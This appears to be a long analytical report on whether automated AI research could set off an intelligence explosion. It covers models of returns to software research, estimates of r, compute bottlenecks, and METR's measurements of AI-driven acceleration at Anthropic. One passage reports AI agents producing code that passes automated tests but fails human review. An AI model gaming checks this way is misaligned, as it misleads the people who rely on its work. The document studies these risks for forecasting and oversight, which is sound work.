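Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with an example in their 2025 report for Forethought. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same computers can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. The workforce keeps doubling, but each doubling takes longer than the last, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle.

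Now suppose that each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The second doubling takes three papers and 1.5 months, and the third takes 4.5 papers and just over a month. Discoveries still get harder, but progress speeds up, and in this example software becomes infinitely efficient after eight months. Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before, and slows down if it takes more.

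### The standard model

Most forecasts of a software explosion use a model that Jones, the economist of weak links, published in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. In the version for AI, the rate at which software efficiency $A$ improves depends on the amount of research labour $L$ and on how efficient software already is:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}.$$

The constant $\delta$ sets the overall speed. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1 and measures how much extra labour helps at a given moment. At $\lambda = 0.6$, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At $\beta = 0.5$, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate of software by about 30% if labour stays the same.

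Once AI does all the research, labour depends on software. If $C$ is the compute that runs the AI researchers, then $L = C \times A$, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many of them. Putting this into the equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta},$$

so the growth rate of software is $\delta C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$. With $C$ fixed, this rate rises as software improves if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, and falls if it is smaller. The returns to software research are therefore

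$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta},$$

and progress accelerates when $r$ is above 1.

Researchers can estimate this ratio before AI does all the research, because it equals the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, whether humans or AI do the research. If human researchers had to double their cumulative effort to make software 2.3 times as efficient, $r$ was about 1.2.

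The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "$r$" for the whole exponent, $1+\lambda-\beta$. His $r$ and the usual one cross 1 at the same point but otherwise differ. For example, at $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$, his is 1.1 and the usual one is 1.2.

Ord also points out that the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence, because the number of AI researchers grows but none is cleverer than the first. Eth and Davidson allow for smarter AI by counting any improvement as a doubling of software if it raises AI's research output as much as doubling the number of copies would.

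### Just above and just below the threshold

In this model, each doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last when $\beta$ is 0.5 ($r = 1.2$), and about 11% more when $\beta$ is 0.75 ($r = 0.8$).

| Total improvement in software | Time at $r = 1.2$ | Time at $r = 0.8$ |
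|---|---|---|
| 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 7.5 months | 17 months |
| 20 doublings (about a million-fold) | 11 months | 5 years |
| 30 doublings (about a billion-fold) | 13 months | 16 years |

At the recent rate of about threefold a year, a thousandfold improvement would take more than six years. With automated research, it takes less than a year and a half, even in the case where progress later fizzles out. Over this first stretch, the initial speed of the AI researchers matters more than which side of the threshold they are on. The threshold matters far more later, when the case above it finishes within months and the case below it takes many years.

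The fizzle also assumes that nobody adds any compute. If $C$ keeps growing, software progress below the threshold settles at a steady pace, where the growth in labour just makes up for ideas getting harder to find. Writing $g_A$ and $g_C$ for the growth rates of software and compute, this means $\beta g_A = \lambda (g_C + g_A)$, or

$$g_A = \frac{r}{1-r}\, g_C.$$

At $r = 0.8$, software grows four times as fast as compute in these terms. If the compute for AI researchers grew 1.5-fold a year, software efficiency would grow about fivefold a year. This $r$ is the same quantity as $g$ in the simple loop from the comment on Greenblatt's note.

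### Estimates of r

The best data come from image recognition. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis by Epoch AI that compares the number of researchers in the field with the compute needed to train a system to a given accuracy. Its central estimate of $r$ is 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem.

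None of these fields measures exactly what the model requires, which is how much more research a fixed set of chips can do. Image recognition shows how quickly the compute needed for training falls. Eth and Davidson think this makes 1.4 too low, because more efficient training also lets a company build more capable AI. But the historical gains came while researchers had more compute every year. Allowing for both, they put $r$ between about 0.5 and 2 when compute stops growing.

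Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, set out a similar calculation step by step:

| Adjustment | $r$ afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point from image recognition | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also gives more capable AI | 2.8 |
| AI also improves after its main training, for example through fine-tuning | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
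| Researchers no longer get bigger machines on which new methods start to work | 1.7 |
| Ideas get harder to find between now and 2030 | 1.2 |

Some of these steps have better evidence than others. For the doubling from 1.4 to 2.8, Davidson and Houlden had small machine learning experiments that suggested a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggested 2.5. The cut from 4 to 3 is a judgement. The cut from 3 to 1.7 comes from two measurements of efficiency in image recognition. Epoch AI estimated that efficiency doubled every nine months, while OpenAI, measuring at a fixed level of performance, found that it doubled every 16 months.

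The final figure is only slightly above 1, so any of the larger steps could change the answer. Without the adjustment for more capable AI, for instance, it would be about 0.6. Davidson and Houlden therefore use a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6, and think there is about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first.

Newer estimates of $r$ are a little higher. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, rely on figures from Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. If $r$ stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation.

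Those estimates credit researchers with all the progress, although compute helped to produce it. A simple correction treats research effort as labour to the power $\alpha$ times compute for experiments to the power $1-\alpha$. If compute stays fixed, only the labour part can grow, and the condition for acceleration becomes

$$\alpha \frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1.$$

A company that spends sensibly will divide its budget between labour and compute roughly in proportion to these exponents, so $\alpha$ should be close to labour's share of research costs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. Multiplying 1.2 and 1.9 by a third gives about 0.4 and 0.6, well below the threshold. Using Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 instead gives about 0.7 and 1.05.

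This correction removes the apparent safety margin, but it doesn't show that AI progress would fizzle. If Davidson and Houlden are right to double $r$ to account for more capable AI, the corrected range for $r$ with an $\alpha$ of a third is 0.8 to 1.3. Whether $r$ is above 1 depends mainly on how much more a smarter AI researcher achieves than an extra copy of the old one, and the historical data provide little evidence about that.

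### How much progress an explosion would bring

Davidson and Houlden also simulated what would happen after full automation. They started by replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, and held compute constant. Besides $r$, the result depends mostly on the initial speed-up and on how much better software can get.

For the initial speed-up of software progress, they use a range from 2 to 32 with a median of 8. The median is cautious, since their own evidence points to higher figures. Five AI researchers' answers about this scenario imply a speed-up of about 10, or about 28 when they considered each source of improvement separately, such as fewer bugs or smaller experiments. A calculation with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.6$ gives 15. In that calculation, thinking 30 times as fast multiplies progress by 30<sup>0.5</sup>, or about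 5.5, while having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only 30<sup>0.3</sup>, or about 2.8, because parallel workers get in each other's way.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that software could become between a million and 10<sup>16</sup> times as efficient before reaching its limits. If the first such AI takes 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP to train and a person learns with about 10<sup>24</sup>, training can become 10,000 times as efficient just by matching human learning. They also list ways AI could learn more efficiently than people. A human expert, for example, spends only a small part of her life studying her field, and her brain can't copy what another brain has learned. They regard their estimate of these further gains as largely guesswork. In the simulation, $r$ falls steadily as software approaches the limit, so every explosion eventually ends.

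| Progress at the recent rate | Chance it happens within a year | Chance it happens within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 60% | 40% |
| 10 years or more | 20% | 10% |

A year of progress here includes gains from both software and growing compute, which Davidson and Houlden assume are equally important. With compute fixed, three years of overall progress therefore requires six years' worth of software progress.

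The 60% figure is therefore weaker evidence for an explosion than it looks. If software progress became eight times as fast and never accelerated further, a year would bring eight years of software progress, or four years of progress overall, so the median speed-up is enough to pass the three-year mark even at $r = 1$. Ten years of progress in one year would be much harder to reach, because software progress would have to average 20 times its old pace.

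Davidson and Houlden also ran a version in which the speed-up builds gradually over several years, so that earlier AI has already made some of the easier discoveries. Their broad conclusion stayed the same.

### Whether experiments become the bottleneck

The calculations so far assume that labour can always make up for missing compute, even if it does so less and less well. If AI researchers eventually have to wait for experiments whatever they do, the speed-up has a ceiling. Economists describe both possibilities with one formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. With equal weights, research effort is

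$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},$$

where $E$ is compute for experiments and $L$ is labour, both set to 1 at the start. The parameter $\rho$ measures how well one can replace the other. If $\rho$ is negative and $E$ stays at 1, the term $L^{\rho}$ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so $R$ can never exceed $2^{-1/\rho}$. That is 32 at $\rho = -0.2$ and 2 at $\rho = -1$.

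| Increase in labour | Effort at $\rho = 0$ | Effort at $\rho = -0.2$ | Effort at $\rho = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000-fold | 32 | 10 | 2 |
| A million-fold | 1,000 | 24 | 2 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 | 2 |

The column for $\rho = 0$ is the earlier rule with $\alpha = 0.5$. For a tenfold increase in labour, the results for $\rho = 0$ and $\rho = -0.2$ are hard to tell apart, so a company could automate much of its research without finding out whether it faces a ceiling. If extra effort has diminishing returns, the ceiling on progress is lower than the ceiling on effort. For example, at $\lambda = 0.6$, a 32-fold increase in effort makes progress eight times as fast.

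Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from the behaviour of four AI companies. They use the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$, which is below 1 whenever there is a ceiling. They show that when $\sigma$ is below 1, software progress on fixed compute can accelerate indefinitely only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They think this is implausible, partly because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

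Their method relies on prices. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The more a company responds to such a change by buying compute instead of hiring people, the better compute must be at replacing them. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and estimated $\sigma$ in two ways:

- If what matters is the total amount of research compute, $\sigma$ is about 2.6. Labour and compute replace each other easily, and there is no ceiling.
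- If what matters is the number of experiments near the size of the best models, $\sigma$ is about -0.1. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without more large experiments.

The results differ so much because compute got cheaper while full-sized experiments got more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If compute is measured in calculations, it looks like they switched to the cheaper input, but if it is measured in large experiments, it looks like they paid more for something they couldn't do without.

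The data can't show which way of counting is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third as large as training compute. This fits poorly with an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments. The error would matter little if the true ratio were constant, but if it changed over time, the estimate for large experiments could be badly wrong. The other estimate is fragile too. It fell from 2.6 to 0.9, just inside the range where there is a ceiling, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently.

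Eth and Davidson argue that automated researchers could work around a shortage of experiments. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute that each experiment needs, and researchers can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Automated researchers could also work more on fine-tuning and other methods that need less compute.

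Making experiments more efficient doesn't help if they have to keep up with the best models, because companies use the same efficiency gains to make those models bigger. Using small experiments to predict full-size results could help. If researchers can always learn from experiments a thousandth of the full size, they have a thousand times as many useful experiments, but that number still doesn't grow over time. Whitfill and Wu's ceiling disappears only if AI keeps getting better at learning from small experiments.

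Davidson and Houlden draw a different conclusion from the same facts. Software has improved quickly even though the number of full-sized experiments that researchers can run has barely grown. This suggests that a fixed supply of large experiments wouldn't stop progress. But progress might not accelerate, because extra researchers might still have nothing to test their ideas on.

### Other limits on the loop

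AI may also automate some research tasks before others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a period in which some tasks still need people. In this model, better technology lets each chip do more AI research and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks complement each other, the slower of these two improvements determines the overall pace. Even a billion AI researchers would have to wait for the human staff, as in Amdahl's law, unless the share of tasks that need people kept falling. If that share fell from 10% to 1%, the same staff could spend ten times as long on each remaining task.

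Even fully automated research might improve only some parts of AI. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes whose compute requirements add together. If both need the same amount of compute and AI reduces one's requirement to almost nothing, the total falls by about half and then stops falling. AI progress would look explosive for a while, but the growth would not last. They expect such growth spurts because AI is likely to do best at problems whose answers are easy to check, such as making a model run faster on existing chips. The gains from that kind of work can be limited, since code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

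Cunningham and colleagues also consider an extreme case in which better methods help only in large training runs. AI capability then depends on $\min(A,T) \times T$, where $T$ is training compute. Once $A$ is greater than $T$, better algorithms don't increase capability until the company can train larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments suggesting that some past progress was of this kind. If so, historical estimates of $r$ are too optimistic for a world with fixed compute.

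Data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the present rate of progress. Models can generate their own data to fill the gap in AI research, where success is often easy to check, but this is harder in biology and other fields that depend on slow experiments. A shortage of data would therefore be more likely to limit an explosion to some fields than to prevent it.

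### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI must raise research productivity before progress can accelerate without more staff or compute. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. They put the return to research at 1 because software efficiency and research effort, including compute for experiments, have both recently grown about threefold a year. Each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute has added about 6.5 points to the index. For progress to sustain itself, each point must therefore raise research productivity by about 1/6.5, or 15%.

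Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If AI made research four times as productive over that period, each point raised productivity by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold increase is almost certainly too high, so the feedback loop between AI and research was not sustaining itself.

But this is an average, and the value of a point has probably been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those would have been worth about 19%, which is more than enough. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

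### How long each round takes

AI improves in rounds, although the standard model treats improvement as continuous. Researchers have an idea, test it and build it into a system, which then helps with the next idea. Ord calls the length of one round the *generation time*. It can be seconds for AI that rewrites the instructions and tools around a model, months for a new training run, and decades for a new way of making chips.

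At $r = 1.2$ and a first doubling of one month, the standard model predicts infinitely efficient software after about 15 months. Nobody takes this literally, but Ord shows that even the mathematical result depends on rounds getting shorter without limit. In an example he takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers need two years to double the speed of computers. On the faster computers, the next doubling takes them one year, then six months, then three. If the time keeps halving, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

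If no round can take less than a month, at most 12 rounds fit into a year. Each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite, however large the steps are. Capability can still outpace any exponential growth without ever reaching infinity. For example, a measure of capability that started at 2 and squared itself every month would reach 256 after three months and about 18 billion billion after six.

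Conversely, small steps suffice if the rounds shorten fast enough. If each round adds one point and takes half as long as the last, the score passes any given number in less than twice the length of the first round. Rounds that last a month, half a month, a third of a month and so on do not shorten fast enough, because their total length grows without limit.

Training is the most obvious obstacle to shorter rounds. In the case with $r = 1.2$, the 30th doubling takes about four days, but Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use part of each improvement to shorten training. If methods became 30 times as efficient, a company could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. Davidson and Houlden included this trade-off in their simulation, and it barely changed the chance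 of three years of progress in one year.

Ord doubts that rounds can keep shrinking indefinitely. He finds it plausible that growth in an explosion would accelerate at first, while AI replaces slow human work and the rounds get shorter. Once they can't get any shorter, progress would continue at a steady but much faster exponential rate, then level off as software approaches its limits.

Premise 5 can still be true despite this objection, because an intelligence explosion needs a long period of acceleration, not an infinite one. Ord adds that AI progress could be dangerously fast even without acceleration, since a steady tenfold pace would bring a decade of progress every year.

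His argument is a more serious problem for anyone who hopes to recognise an explosion from early data. Whether growth heads towards infinity depends on its whole future course. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would never reach infinity if the pattern continued, even though it would look at first as if it might. Similarly, an estimate of $r$ above 1 today is evidence about the next few doublings, but much weaker evidence about the 20th.

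### Experiments that could settle r

Better statistics on past progress would be of limited help, because compute, staff and data all grew together and their effects are hard to separate. Cunningham and colleagues suggest separating them with an experiment in which AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive with human staff, but a company could vary the amount of AI labour instead. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers would add almost nothing without more compute, there is probably a low ceiling on how much AI labour alone can speed up research.

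Tests at several model sizes would help show which of Whitfill and Wu's two measures is better, total research compute or the number of large experiments. Researchers could take methods that did well in small models and check how many still work in larger ones. If most do, total research compute is the better measure, and labour can replace a good deal of it. If many fail, or if small tests miss the methods that matter most at full size, the supply of large experiments limits progress. Training old and new algorithms on the same data would show how much of the apparent software progress came from better data.

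Spending records would improve the estimates without any experiment. Cunningham and colleagues want to know how companies divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI researchers, but found no public figures for spending on AI researchers. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring companies to report this spending, and Ord suggests that the reports also include generation times.

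The missing figure is becoming more important. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. An analyst who counted only staff and experiments would miss this extra effort, credit the resulting progress to the researchers, and get too high a value for $r$. Only a few companies have enough compute to run the experiments at full size, and they also hold the records.

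## How much AI already speeds up AI research

AI companies have published only a little of their data on how much AI speeds up their research, but in autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR examine much of its unpublished data. Before that, the most careful evidence came from trials with programmers outside these companies.

### METR's trials with programmers

In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source programmers work through 246 real tasks on projects they knew well. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use it.

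METR's trial assigned AI help to tasks at random, so the programmers couldn't save it for the tasks that suited it, as people do in ordinary work. But the trial used models that are now very old, and these programmers knew their code so well that an assistant had little to add. Their misjudgment of their own speed is still relevant. They thought they were working at 1.25 times their normal speed, but METR measured about 0.84, so they overestimated their speed by about half.

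Automatic tests can also make AI look more useful than it is. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that AI agents often wrote code that passed the tests but rarely code that would pass a manual review. According to METR's *Notes*, even in March 2026 software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard set of tests.

A second trial, which METR (2026) reported in February, used newer tools and more programmers. Those who had also taken part in the first trial needed about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less. Neither result was statistically distinguishable from no effect, but METR thought both probably underestimated the time saved, because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't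 want to do without AI.

This kind of selection can hide much of the benefit. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the others. Across all ten, AI saves 25% of her time. If she keeps three of the five tasks AI speeds up out of the trial, the saving on the remaining seven is only 14%. Some programmers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR decided to redesign the experiment.

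Measures of speed leave out how much the work is worth, so in a May 2026 survey of AI users, METR (2026) asked separately about *speed uplift*, the difference in how long tasks take, and *value uplift*, the difference in how much useful work people get done. If AI lets a researcher draw twenty charts in the time one used to take, her speed uplift on charts is 20. But if she wouldn't have bothered with the other nineteen before, they probably aren't worth much, and her value uplift is much lower. Value uplift can also be higher than speed uplift, if AI lets people take on more valuable work than they could manage before.

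### Anthropic's own figures

Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase by mid-2026, as Tom's Hardware reported. Anthropic put the share for September at over 90% in a securities filing. It has also published these figures:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the hardest, least-specified coding tasks | 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
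| Speed-up of training code in an internal test | About 3-fold (May 2025) | About 52-fold (April 2026) |
| Code merged per engineer, relative to 2021–2025 | 1 | 8 (second quarter of 2026) |
| AI research and development work led by Claude | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |

The first two rows show that Claude got much better at the engineering side of AI research, but not that research sped up by a similar factor. A 52-fold speed-up is possible only if the original code was very slow, but engineers have already removed most of the waste from the code that trains a leading model.

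The share of research led by Claude comes closest to what premise 1 is about. People still supervised that research, and Anthropic estimated the share by having its own models rate the work. The models might have overstated how much Claude led, but the same bias would probably have affected the February figure, so it can't easily explain such a large rise. The effect on speed is harder to work out. If the 26% took no time and AI made no difference to the rest, then by Amdahl's law research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher because AI also helps with the work that people lead, or lower because supervising Claude takes time.

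Anthropic's staff give much higher estimates of their own uplift. In late 2025, some of the company's heaviest Claude users reported a median uplift of about 2. The figure for Mythos Preview in spring 2026 was about 4. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October, staff said in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

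If Anthropic's staff overestimated their speed by the same proportion as the programmers in METR's first trial, the 12 would become about 8. They may not have, since the two groups did different work with very different models. Cotra notes that the 12 is surprisingly close to 10, her own rough estimate of the uplift now needed to keep progress at twice its old pace. The match is mildly reassuring, but both numbers are so uncertain that it could easily be chance.

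METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, partly because of a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor, and that its own research had shown that people answer such questions badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

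More importantly for timelines, the same review said that Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully automate research but had largely overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed it up before then. A model could provide a large speedup even if everyone surveyed says it can't replace a researcher.

### From code to research

Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise in code "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity, not quality. Kwa still argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the rise implies that coding agents alone give individual researchers an uplift above 2.

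A simple version of those assumptions shows how eight can turn into two. Suppose that a researcher's output depends on the amount of code $Q$ and on everything else she does, $X$, as

$$Q^{s} X^{1-s},$$

where $s$ is the share of her working time that she spends on code. If AI multiplies the code she produces per hour by eight, and she divides her time as before, her output rises by a factor of $8^{s}$.

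| Share of time spent on code | Uplift from eight times as much code |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 |
| 33% | 2 |
| 50% | 2.8 |

The gain is smaller than eightfold because code is only one input to her research. More code lets her test more ideas, but she still has to think of them, wait for the results and interpret them. The calculation also assumes that a line of AI code is as useful as one she would have written herself. If half of the new code were worthless, she would in effect have four times as much code, and at a 33% share her uplift would be only 1.6.

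With Kwa's exponent of 0.55 and no change in computing power, an uplift of 2 would make research on algorithms go only about 1.5 times as fast. By this reasoning, the code figures from mid-2026 suggest that research has really sped up, but by well under a factor of two.

The amount of code written has since become an even poorer guide to how much AI speeds up research. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. The baselines differ, so this isn't directly comparable with the eightfold figure. When code takes almost no effort to produce, people use it for things that are barely worth doing, so each extra line is weaker evidence of faster research.

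### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report said that AI made the company's research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Benzinga (2026) notes that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvement. A private version of the report, which Brinsa describes, put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

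The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling. As Cotra summarises it, the company crosses the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

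METR based its review on a much larger investigation, which it published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR had scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released, but it neither requested nor received access to those models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

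Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's best scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

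That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from METR's choices in the analysis, such as which models to include and what distribution of task difficulty to assume. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave 1.4.

Unreleased models affected the result. The internal models newer than Mythos also scored above the old trend, which makes a lasting change more likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that from public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single large jump, with the usual rate of progress before and after it. METR could also date each model from the day most employees could use it, when it could start to speed up their work.

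### What readers can't check

Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR could say when it did. According to the assessment, Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the removed evidence. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between improving capabilities and safety.

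Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could help other AI developers go faster. This is plausible, since data on which methods are working would be valuable to a competitor, and an evaluator needs the same data to explain an acceleration. Anthropic would have had this reason to redact the data whether the effect was large or small, so we can infer little about the evidence from the redactions alone.

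They do affect how confident a reader can be in the conclusion. The public analysis alone gives a central estimate of 1.9, alternatives from 1.1 to 2.9, and a lower figure for the industry as a whole. A reader who relies only on that analysis should believe that Anthropic has probably sped up, but could reasonably put the factor nearer 1.5 than 2. To conclude more than that, she has to trust METR's judgement of evidence she hasn't seen.

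There are good reasons to trust METR's estimate. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and it openly criticised the redactions even though it acknowledged that companies might deny it access in future as a result. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and had a colleague without that conflict review the member's work. But METR's staff disagreed with each other, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second team with the same access might have settled on a different number.

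### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Factors other than AI had probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration to credit to AI.

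If progress is $P$ times as fast as before and AI accounts for a share $a$ of the increase, then AI alone would have raised the pace to $1 + a(P-1)$ times its earlier rate.

| Overall pace | Pace from AI alone, if it accounts for 80% | If it accounts for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2 |

METR's central figures give 1.8, close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. In the table, the overall pace matters at least as much as AI's share. Lowering AI's share from 80% to 50% reduces the result from 1.8 to 1.5, while lowering the overall pace from 2 to 1.3 reduces it to 1.24.

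A researcher told METR in an interview that staff used to skip some experiments because the coding alone could take up to two days, but that they now use AI to try many more ideas. These extra experiments are probably worth less on average than those people already thought were worth two days' work, but some will succeed, and nobody could have predicted which.

The faster progress may come from reinforcement learning rather than from AI's help with research. In the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist responded to METR's assessment by pointing to an earlier acceleration. The industry's best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024. Nearly all of that change came from OpenAI, which had introduced reasoning models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. AI agents were still too weak to have caused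 the acceleration. Anthropic's scores began to rise about twice as fast only in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

This would help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers, since much of the industry had already sped up before October 2025. Alternatively, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR also acknowledges that an unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger.

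Nostalgebraist's explanation fits the public scores well, and it fits METR's view that other factors mattered a great deal in late 2025. It is harder to reconcile with METR's view that AI is the main reason progress was still fast a year later, but the reasons for that view are redacted. The two explanations predict different rates of future progress. OpenAI's scores kept rising at a roughly steady rate after its jump in 2024. If Anthropic is following the same pattern, its pace should stay near the present level, but if AI is the main cause and keeps getting better at research, the pace should rise further.

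Even if nostalgebraist is right about the jump, AI could still be speeding up Anthropic's research somewhat. The case for premise 2 would then depend on the code figures and the staff's estimates, which suggest the effect is real but measure it poorly.

### Longer tasks and weak judgement

METR also follows what AI can do without a person's help. To measure a model's time horizon, it collects tasks, records or estimates how long skilled people need for each, and has the model attempt them. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve of the form

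$$\text{chance of success} = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^{b}},$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs and $b$ sets how quickly success falls off. The time horizon is $H$, because the chance is exactly one half when $t = H$. A model with a horizon of 27 hours does not work for 27 hours. It may finish a task in a fraction of that time, and at $b = 1$ it would complete tasks that take a person about 7 hours 80% of the time.

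The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. It found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year, compared with little more than threefold a year at the older rate of one doubling every 7 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

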